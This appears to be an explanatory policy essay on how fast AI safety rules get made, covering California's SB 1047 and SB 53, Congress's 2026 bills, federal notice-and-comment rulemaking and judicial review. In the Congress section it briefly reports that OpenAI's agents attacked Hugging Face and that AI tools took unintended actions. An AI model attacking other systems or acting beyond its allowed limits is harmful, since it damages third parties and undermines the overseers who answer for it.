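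Both expect crisis laws to get weaker afterwards. They disagree about whether the weakening corrects mistakes or undoes protection, and there are examples of each. Regulators had expected one internal-controls requirement in Sarbanes-Oxley to cost an average company about $91,000 a year, but a survey of mostly large companies found first-year costs of more than $4 million. Congress later exempted smaller companies, which looks like a correction. In 2018 Congress also raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the stricter rules of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve listed weaker standards among the causes in its own review. That looks more like the loss of protection Coffee describes, although the Fed also blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors.

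Coffee's argument is harder to apply to AI because legislators can rebuild a banking system after a crash, but the crisis that moves them to regulate AI could be irreversible. A serious incident that causes little damage would be a better opportunity for sponsors, but they may not get one first. Romano's concern about ignorance also applies, because an incident draws attention to one danger and legislators may write the whole law around it.

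### California's two attempts

California's experience is close to an experiment on what a veto achieves. Its legislature passed a frontier AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Experts then studied the subject for months, and a second bill became law exactly one year after the veto.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes such as cyberattacks on infrastructure. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May.

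As the bill advanced, Wiener made concessions. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, as well as models of similar ability. A later version also required that the training cost more than $100 million, apparently to reassure startups that falling computing prices wouldn't bring them under the law. In August he dropped a proposed new regulator and the threat of perjury charges, and limited when the state could seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had suggested several of these changes, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress still opposed it. Its supporters included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

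One objection concerned open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, and critics such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that liability for what others did with those copies would end open releases. The final bill limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but it still required reasonable care against harm from modified versions. Whether that requirement was a defect depends on how dangerous the most capable open models are. If one could help a novice make a pathogen, discouraging its release would serve the law's purpose.

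Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might turn out just as dangerous. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it hadn't overridden any governor in more than forty years.

Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding salaries, hardware purchases and earlier experiments. Some people concluded that SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have been obsolete within months. V3 also used only about a thirtieth of the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have covered it even without the cost threshold. Defenders could answer that the bill was for frontier models, where new dangers appear first and training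 keeps getting more expensive.

The more serious problem was that the cost threshold, which had helped Wiener win support, would have been hard to change. From 2027 a state agency could have adjusted the threshold for the number of operations, but the $100 million was fixed in the statute, apart from inflation. As training became cheaper, models of the same ability would have fallen below it. Correcting that would have required another coalition to get a new bill through both chambers and past the governor.

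When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead work on a better approach. Their group published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders verify those disclosures, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also warned against relying on training computation alone to decide which models to cover. The final version noted that evidence of AI contributing to weapons risks had grown since the March draft.

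Wiener put much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
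| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The highest penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million for a model whose training computation cost $1 billion. An intermediate version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. The report had recommended disclosure with outside verification, and the law kept mainly the disclosure.

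These changes won over some opponents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed it, though it had lobbied to let companies comply through federal or European commitments instead. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53, which required less of companies but didn't fix the flaw he had given as his reason for the veto. SB 53 covers the same very large models and exempts developers with little revenue from most of its duties, so a small, dangerous model would escape it as it would have escaped SB 1047.

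The extra year improved some of the drafting. A threshold based on revenue protects startups without depending on the price of computation, and a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year. People also studied the subject during the delay. However, the main duties started a year later than they would have under SB 1047, and the new law dropped the power to penalise a reckless release. If SB 1047 would have driven away open research without preventing any harm, California benefited from the veto. But if a developer releases a model that a careful developer would have held back, the state will have a published safety plan and no ban to enforce.

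### Congress through December 2026

Congress also began early. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of private meetings on AI, the first of which included the heads of OpenAI, Meta and Tesla. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who had objected at the time, call doing so much of the work behind closed doors a consequential mistake. If a legislature spends months deliberating mostly in private, outsiders can't check whether the industry is shaping the result.

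In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have set federal rules for frontier developers and overridden state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month, a House committee advanced a smaller Obernolte bill that would write the government's existing AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

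Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In endorsements that Capitol Releases collected, Nat Purser of the AI auditing organisation AVERI credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the strong auditing provisions and narrower limits on state law. The advocacy group ARI titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

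The bill then stalled in committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and was still there in early September, although Kelley reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a markup that month. On September 16, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to the chamber's leaders. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). (Saxena's count of eleven covered only the summer.) The House could act on AI when the issue was electricity costs. The Associated Press reported that it passed a bill that same week on what data centres pay for power.

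The obstacles resembled those in Tsebelis's theory. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no safety bill had a critical mass of support. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would gain support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch approach and the overriding of state laws with a weak federal standard. Some members therefore objected that the proposals were too strong and others that they were too weak, which left very little that everyone would accept.

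*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" under the companies' control. Unanimous consent skips the usual debate and votes, but a single objection defeats it. Kennedy was certain that no other AI bill could pass before the November elections and thought one probably couldn't pass in the weeks after them.

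Democrats then won both chambers. Hickok and Rotenberg note that more than half of voters in exit polls called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported plans for independent testing of advanced models and clearer liability for harm. In the House, Trahan planned to lead on both, and Zoe Lofgren, who hoped to chair the Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations". AI also became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026) described Van Hollen's proposal to move bipartisan safety bills and set up a joint committee on AI. Van Hollen was answering a letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) that criticised the Senate for acting too slowly and suggested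 a Senate select committee.

The election removed some veto points but not all of them. In January, committee chairs and floor leaders who want a bill will replace ones who don't. But according to Hickenlooper's letter, the Democrats will have at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to break a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. Claims Journal describes two possible ways around the President. Democrats could attach AI provisions to a bill that must pass every year, which relies on a coalition that members built for another purpose and may mean the provisions get less scrutiny. Or a crisis could create enough support, as Coffee would expect.

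*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were in circulation by early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would give the government some power to block dangerous models.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
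- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. It is still a discussion draft, from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

None of these was law, and their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in January.

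### Better text, smaller coalition

For people who want strong safety rules, the proposals improved during 2026. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, while none of the December bills would override stronger state laws. If Congress had rushed the June draft into law, the veto points in Congress would now make it hard to undo.

It is less clear that deliberation caused these improvements. The changes from the June draft to the FRONTIER Act came from outside criticism and took seven weeks. The larger changes followed the attack on Hugging Face and an election in which voters cared about AI. Those events affected what politicians were willing to support more than what they knew. Committees had time to study the bill in the months in between, but there is little sign that the wait itself improved it.

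The stronger bill also has less Republican support. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte is still talking with Trahan but hasn't formally signed on to her new bill, and that SAFE, which Maloy backs, is the only bipartisan bill of the three. Trump's position may matter more than either party's. In September he denied that AI needed any guardrails besides himself, but by December a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. If he now wants something like the audits in the bills, more kinds of law could pass than his earlier statements suggest. But he may prefer to keep such decisions in the White House, where they don't need a vote in Congress.

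Developers have benefited most clearly from the delay so far, since no federal statute on frontier safety applied to them in 2026. State governments also benefited because their own laws stayed in force. Congress, however, still lacked information. In October, Lofgren and other House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases in which their AI tools had taken unintended actions, according to Claims Journal. A reporting statute would have required the companies to disclose these cases.

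Even if Congress passed SAFE as early as June 2027, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not take effect until December 2028, 18 months later. In that time, METR's time horizons would grow about sixfold if they doubled every seven months, and more than twentyfold if they doubled every four.

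## Notice and comment: public consultation before a regulation

Much of a law like SAFE would take effect only through regulations, which also take time to write. Agencies usually write them through notice and comment, which dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Experts on the procedure disagree about how much the comments matter. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who called the procedure "one of the greatest inventions of modern government". Donald Elliott, once the top lawyer at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), compared it to Japanese Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that really happens elsewhere. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) found a good deal of evidence for Elliott's view.

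### What each step should catch

Suppose the reporting duty has passed Congress, and Commerce has to decide which test results count as dangerous. Staff start by gathering facts, many of which only the developers have. A career official at the EPA told Wagner and colleagues that chemical companies knew far more about the toxicity of their products than the agency's toxicologists did. Talking to developers early should keep Commerce from basing the rule on a test that developers no longer use.

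The draft then goes to OIRA at the White House, where other agencies can point out conflicts. The Energy Department might notice, for example, that the form asks companies to write down nuclear secrets. Lobbyists can also request meetings at this stage. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, a study of more than 1,500 rules, Haeder and Yackee (2015) found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

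Next, Commerce publishes the proposal, and people usually have 30 to 60 days to comment. If the final rule departs from the proposal in a way nobody could have anticipated, a court may strike it down, and the agency would have to publish a proposal and take comments again. This protects people from surprises, but it also encourages agencies to settle nearly everything before they publish. A typical proposal for a major rule is at least scores of pages long, and often hundreds (Pierce 2012, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*).

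The comments should reveal what officials missed and what developers preferred not to mention, such as the incentive to stop testing. Since the 1970s, courts have expected agencies to explain why they reject comments that challenge a rule's factual or legal basis. This requirement should expose decisions that officials can't justify.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee) shows how much agencies' replies to public comments have grown. In 1959, officials issuing a final rule on two national parks wrote only that they had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986, a rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, came with nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering the comments.

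The rule takes effect after another OIRA review and at least thirty more days, but the agency may still revise it. The EPA revised every chemical testing rule that Wagner and colleagues studied.

### How procedure helps politicians keep watch

Making agencies consult helps catch mistakes, but in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argue that procedure also lets elected politicians watch and steer the agencies they have given power to. Members of Congress can't follow thousands of technical decisions, and officials may depart from what a law's supporters wanted. But an agency that has to announce its plans can't surprise Congress with a finished rule. People who would lose from the proposal complain to their representatives, who then have weeks or months to hold a hearing or threaten to cut the agency's budget.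 The comments also show politicians who cares about the issue, and how much.

Congress can also influence a regulation by choosing a procedure that favours the groups it wants to help. Moran's bill already directs Commerce to consult AI developers. If it also required Commerce to pay independent biosecurity labs to review each draft, the reporting thresholds would probably be stricter.

On this theory, a comment period can be worth having even if no comment improves a rule. The weakness is that only people who notice the proposal complain, and they tend to have lawyers.

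Agencies also use timing to escape this sort of control. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Potter analysed more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. Agencies slowed down significantly when the President, Congress or the courts were more likely to disagree with them, apparently to wait for a better political climate, and sped up when the climate was good. The complexity of the rules didn't explain the pattern. A rule that takes three years has therefore not necessarily had three years of scrutiny, since officials may have spent one of them waiting for an election.

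### How long it takes

In 1992 the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that courts, Congress and the White House had placed so many demands on rulemaking that agencies were avoiding it. Most specialists in administrative law came to accept this claim, known as the ossification thesis, largely because of case studies.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, measured how long federal agencies took to produce 361 major rules issued between 2005 and 2014, each with an economic effect of $100 million or more. It counted from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of rules in progress, to the final rule's publication in the Federal Register. The median was 401 days. Nearly half the rules took less than a year, and about 11% took more than five years.

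The time taken to make a major rule varied widely between agencies. The median was just over a year for the office that runs Medicare, while the EPA's air office typically took two and a half years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work, issued only four major rules in the whole period, and they took a decade on average. Many of Medicare's major rules are annual updates to payment rates, so a first-ever rule on dangerous AI capabilities would probably resemble the EPA's rules more closely.

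Thirteen months may be reasonable for a rule on workplace ladders, but it is a long time for a rule on AI. METR's time horizons would more than triple in that period even if they doubled only every seven months.

Jason and Susan Yackee have tested the ossification thesis more directly. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* describes their 2010 study of 14,495 rules from across the government. Agencies finished most of these rules well within two years. Rules that went through White House review tended to finish sooner than comparable rules that didn't. White House review seemed to add delay only for the minority of rules that had already dragged on for other reasons. The Yackees suspect that agencies pay more attention to rules that the White House will see.

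*Testing the Ossification Thesis* covers every proposal that the Interior Department put through notice and comment between 1950 and 1990. It compares the years before and after 1976, when ossification had supposedly set in.

| Interior Department rules | Before 1976 | From 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Final rules per year (from 1955) | 62 | 94 |
| Proposals that became final | 89% | 88% |
| Finished within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
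| Finished within a year of the proposal | About 90% | About 65% |

The Interior Department got slower, but it issued more rules than before and abandoned hardly any more of them. It also explained its rules better, with the average final rule from the National Park Service growing from 849 words to 4,014. The Yackees conclude that the evidence for ossification is mixed and fairly weak.

Pierce replied that the Yackees had tested the wrong claim. He argued that nobody thinks routine rules are ossified, and that the problem lies with the hundred or so rules each year that are controversial and expensive. He also objected that the Yackees measured time from the proposal, when much of the work is already done. In the EPA rules that Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied, the agency spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and a year and a half afterwards.

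Cato's later figures partly address this, since they cover the expensive rules that Pierce had in mind and count time before the proposal. But as Cato acknowledges, an agency can work on a rule for a long time before listing it in the Unified Agenda, so 401 days is probably too low for a difficult rule. The size of the underestimate is unknown because agencies rarely record when the idea for a rule first came up.

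### Rules that never appear in the data

All these durations cover only rules that an agency finished. Suppose Commerce starts ten AI rules, finishes four easy ones in a year each, and abandons six hard ones after three years. A study of finished rules would report an average of one year. If a new procedural requirement then deterred Commerce from attempting any hard rules, the average would still be one year, and the requirement would look harmless.

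The Yackees' success rate counts proposals that an agency published and then dropped, but not rules that officials decided weren't worth proposing. The Yackees estimated demand for rules from opinion polls and from how often members of Congress mentioned each agency, and neither suggested a large unmet demand. Both measures are rough, though, and the public could hardly have demanded a rule on a danger it had never heard of. McGarity told them over dinner that he had always claimed rulemaking is slower than it should be, rather than slower than it used to be, and the Yackees wondered whether anyone could test that.

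Some of the waiting has no value. Interior Department officials told the Yackees that drafts could sit for months or years with the department's own lawyers, whose office some called a "black hole", because the lawyers had to deal with court cases first. Assigning some of the lawyers only to rules would have shortened the wait.

A 60-day comment period is only about 15% of Cato's median total of thirteen months, so halving it would save one month.

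### Whether comments prevent capture

If notice and comment protects the public from capture, we would expect people outside the regulated industry to take part and agencies to sometimes listen to them. Jason and Susan Yackee checked for this in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), using almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 fairly obscure rules from 1994 to 2001. They compared what the commenters wanted with how the final rules differed from the proposals. Business groups had sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

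The imbalance between industry and public interest groups starts before an agency publishes its proposal. Wagner, Barnes and Peters used the EPA's own files to count the letters, calls and meetings on 90 rules that limit toxic air pollution from different industries. Interest groups and state governments contacted the EPA an average of 178 times per rule before the agency published a proposal. Industry alone accounted for 84 informal contacts per rule, while public interest groups were mostly absent. During the comment period, industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule and public interest groups sent 2.4. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half the rules.

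According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, a large majority of the changes to the rules favoured the companies. The study's method can't show whether those changes were wrong. It counts a clearer deadline and a severely weakened emissions limit as one weakening each, and an agency should correct a technical mistake no matter who points it out.

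Wagner and colleagues returned to the subject in 2021 with a more varied set of 125 rules. The results depended heavily on the agency:

- **The EPA's chemical testing rules** look the most like capture. Industry sent 89% of the comments, and no public interest group took part at any stage in 31 of the 38 rules. Yet the EPA rejected industry's suggestions about twice as often as it accepted them. It may have been standing firm, or industry may already have got what it mattered most to get before the proposal. When the EPA did change a rule and the coders could tell the direction, 91% of the changes weakened it.
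- **OSHA** heard from many more people, including unions, and held live hearings where participants could question each other's experts. This brought in a lot of evidence, but the authors describe the result as paralysis. The record for a single asbestos rule included about 55,000 pages.
- **The Federal Communications Commission (FCC)** regulates companies that often want opposite things, such as broadcasters and satellite firms. On low-power community radio, it sided with the small stations more often than with the big broadcasters. It also tended to start with open questions instead of a nearly finished text, so outsiders could comment before it had made up its mind.

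Like the EPA's testing rules, a reporting duty for frontier models is technical and directly affects only a few companies. But AI gets far more public attention than chemical testing did, and AI companies disagree with each other. For example, a developer that sells access to a closed model might support strict duties for models that anyone can download. Commerce would learn more from such disagreements if it asked for comments early, as the FCC does.

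Agencies are especially responsive to coalitions of very different organisations, according to research by Maraam Dwidar reported by the Niskanen Center. This suggests that more participation by nonprofits would help, but it also gives companies a reason to pay for support from different kinds of organisations. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched federal comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by large companies' foundations. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it money in the previous year. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were, and more similar than its own were when it had not recently received a donation.

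Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. The nonprofit may be selling its opinion, or the company may be paying for groups that already agree with it to speak up. The second is more innocent, but an official who doesn't know about the money can still mistake the comment for independent support. When a nonprofit the company had recently funded also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's wording. That shows the company got the agency's attention, but it may not have gotten the rule it wanted, because agencies also discuss arguments at length in order to reject them.

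The Commerce Department could fix this problem with almost no delay by asking everyone who comments on an AI rule to disclose any funding from AI developers. It could also ask them to disclose funding from donors who want AI development to stop, since those donors have a stake in the result too.

### The procedure fetish and its critics

The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley argues in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that lawyers have put far too much faith in procedure, which they tend to assume makes agencies legitimate and protects them from capture. Bagley thinks people judge an agency at least as much by whether it is competent, fair and prompt, so an agency that follows every step but never gets anything done will lose their trust. He also thinks procedure can make capture worse, because each added step gives well-funded groups another chance to delay or weaken a rule. The EPA and banking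 evidence supports him on capture. Kimberly Krawiec found that banks and their associations had 93% of the meetings with regulators in one rulemaking under the Dodd-Frank Act.

Pierce's Regulatory Review article gives an example of what an agency can do without such procedures. Steamboat boilers used to explode often and kill many people. In 1852 Congress created a board of inspectors that didn't have to consult the public and whose decisions courts couldn't review. Within three years its rules had cut explosions by more than 80%. But boilers had been exploding for decades, and everyone could see when one did. A board regulating frontier models might have to act on a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone, and would find it harder to tell whether its rules were working.

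Defenders of procedure have a good argument for public comment on AI rules. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, wrote that public comments are most useful for avoiding mistakes "when the stakes are high and the issues novel", which describes AI well. Wagner and colleagues found that agencies take comments seriously even when they reject them. In a 2020 government survey they cite, 49 of 52 agency offices said comments had led to at least some substantive changes. But an earlier study of eleven rules found only one change to the core of a policy.

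Bagley's opponents can also point out that an agency normally needs the same procedure to repeal a rule as to make one. If Commerce could adopt an AI safety rule in a week, the next administration could repeal it just as quickly. Whether this justifies keeping the procedure depends on how good the existing rules are. There are hardly any federal AI rules to protect, so for now the procedure mostly delays new ones.

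Neither side can say much about what would happen without a comment period, because most of the studies compare rules that had one. The 84 contacts per rule between industry and the EPA took place before the public had a formal chance to object, and companies would keep making such contacts without a comment period. Abolishing it would therefore remove the part of the process that outsiders can see and leave the part that industry dominates most. The evidence supports the claim that comments catch some errors but do little to prevent capture, which is weaker than what defenders often claim.

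### The 2024 reporting proposal

Studies of finished rules leave out proposals that never became final, such as the Commerce Department's on frontier models. Cato's method would have excluded that proposal, whereas the Yackees' would have counted it as failed.

The department expected the rule to cover at most about fifteen companies. It asked for comments on how often they should report, how the government should collect and store the reports, and which models and computing clusters should count. Developers had an interest in fewer reports, more secrecy and higher thresholds. Some requests for secrecy would be reasonable, because an attacker who stole red-team results could learn exactly what each model can do. A request to report only once a year would be much harder to justify, since a developer might train and release a dangerous model between two reports.

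An agency has to explain its reasoning only when it issues a final rule, so Commerce never had to say which comments it found convincing. The public waited through a consultation without getting a reasoned answer, which is the main thing a consultation should produce.

If Commerce had needed 401 days from President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, it would have finished the reporting rule in early December 2024, about seven weeks before he left office. The new Congress could still have used its fast-track procedure to cancel a rule finished that late. If Congress had left the rule alone, the reporting duty would probably have survived President Trump's revocation of the order, at least for a while, because his administration would have had to repeal the rule separately. To be reasonably safe from both Congress and the revocation, Commerce would have had to finish by about the summer of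 2024, but it had not even published its proposal by then.

An agency knows when the next election will be, but not who will win. If a rule depends on a President's support, a month of preparation is much less risky in the first year of a term than in the last.

### China's thirty days

China wrote its first rules for generative AI much faster. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on April 11, 2023, and took comments until May 10. It published the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, on July 13, less than eight months after ChatGPT came out, and the measures took effect on August 15. The regulator had a head start because it had issued rules on AI-generated images, audio and text in November 2022.

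The text changed a good deal in those three months:

| | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Not expressly exempt | Exempt if the public can't use the service |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Provider must take effective steps to make it more so |
| After a model produces banned content | Retrain it within three months to prevent a repeat | Fix the problem promptly and report it |
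| Users' real identities | Required | Not mentioned |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | No amount of its own; existing laws apply |

The draft, written in haste, mistakenly required companies to guarantee that their training data was true. No company could have checked every sentence in the trillions of words that language models learn from, so the regulator would have had to ignore its own rule or ban the industry. The regulator corrected the requirement soon after a month of public comments, which may have prompted the change.

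It is harder to tell who caused the changes. The regulator drafted the measures alone, but six other government bodies signed the final version, including some that promote technology and economic growth. Those bodies may have had more influence than the public comments. American agencies must publish a reply to each significant comment, but this regulator didn't, so outsiders can't trace a change to the argument behind it. Nearly every change made the rules easier on companies. Some removed requirements that were impossible to meet, but dropping the fines looks more like a concession.

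China's example is therefore better evidence for a short comment period than for the rest of the process. Thirty days can be enough to find a glaring mistake, but unless comments and replies are published, outsiders can't check whether the companies also won changes they shouldn't have.

### AI in the comment process

Fake comments predate chatbots. When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had submitted more than 7 million. Many of the fakes repeated the same few sentences, which made them easy to group together.

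Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early one to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people he surveyed couldn't tell them from real ones. He told the government what he had done and asked it to disregard them. Today's models write far better and cost almost nothing to run.

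In June 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have discouraged gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments with the help of CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy campaigns. When agency staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they had written nothing. The comments may have affected the outcome, since the margin was only two votes, but the gas industry and many homeowners also had real objections.

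Notice and comment isn't a vote, so federal agencies should weigh comments by their arguments rather than their number, but officials still have to find the good arguments. Officials told Yackee and Yackee about a proposal to protect polar bears that drew more than 600,000 comments, only a small percentage of them substantive. If AI had written each of the others differently, with a plausible technical point in every one, officials would have had to read them all or risk missing one that a court considered significant. An opponent could use this tactic to delay an AI safety rule by months with a few hours of computing.

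AI could also make participation fairer. Wagner, Barnes and Peters think public interest groups stay away from technical rules partly because understanding hundreds of pages costs too much. A charity with five employees can now have a model read the whole proposal overnight, list loopholes and draft a detailed comment for an expert to check. Industry has the same tools, but it could already afford lawyers to do this work, so the charity probably gains more.

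Agencies are using AI too. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Trump administration had built a tool to pick out regulations for repeal, and that the housing department had used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. In January 2026 *ProPublica* reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and get from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in thirty days. The department's top lawyer told staff that the rules didn't need to be perfect, or even very good, just "good enough."

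Using models could save time on AI safety rules, because drafting text and sorting comments take months and nobody outside the agency gains from the wait. If Commerce had used a model to group the comments on its 2024 proposal by argument, its engineers could have started on the difficult ones the next day. The risk is greatest when the agency replies to comments. A model can write a fluent reason for rejecting any comment, including a correct one, and the reply protects the public only if an official has considered whether the commenter is right. Commerce would also face a problem that the Transportation Department doesn't, because the model sorting complaints about frontier developers would very likely come from one of those developers.

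## Judicial review of regulators' decisions

If the Commerce Department answers a sound objection to its reporting rule with a fluent but empty reply, the objector can still sue. Courts normally uphold a rule if the agency had the power to issue it, followed the procedure and gave reasons that fit the evidence. Judges aren't supposed to strike it down just because they would have written a better one.

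### Reasons that fit the evidence

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading example is the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*.

In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to install restraints that work without any effort from the passenger, either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. It had estimated that these restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981 the department's car safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cancelled the requirement before it took effect. NHTSA reasoned that carmakers would put automatic belts in nearly all their cars, that owners could easily detach most of these belts, and that the rule might therefore save few lives.

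All nine justices found this reasoning inadequate. NHTSA could have required airbags if detachable belts were the problem, and it never explained why it hadn't considered that. Five justices added that the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly, because people who don't bother to fasten an ordinary belt may not bother to detach an automatic one.

An agency acts arbitrarily if, for example, it has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem" (*State Farm*, quoted in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Commerce might fail this test if commenters warned that its rule gave developers a reason to stop testing and it issued the rule without responding. The test also protects safety rules, because an agency needs good reasons to repeal one.

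The protection can come late, though. NHTSA cancelled the requirement in October 1981 and lost in court in June 1983. The department issued a new version in July 1984. The original rule would have started with the 1982 models, but carmakers began phasing in the new version with their 1987 models.

### Old statutes and new technology

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently since the statute was new, but an agency applying a decades-old statute to frontier models will have no such long-held view.

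Commerce based its 2024 proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Before *Loper Bright*, it could have defended the proposal by showing that its reading of the Act was reasonable. After the ruling, it would have had to persuade judges that the Act actually covers reports on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

Congress can prevent this argument by stating that the agency decides. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may tell an agency to define a term or to set "reasonable" requirements, and the court then checks only whether the agency stayed within the limits of that authority and reasoned properly. Moran's bill would do this by letting Commerce set the thresholds. If a bill told developers to report "dangerous capabilities" without saying who defines the term, judges would make the final decision about its meaning, possibly years after the first reports came in.

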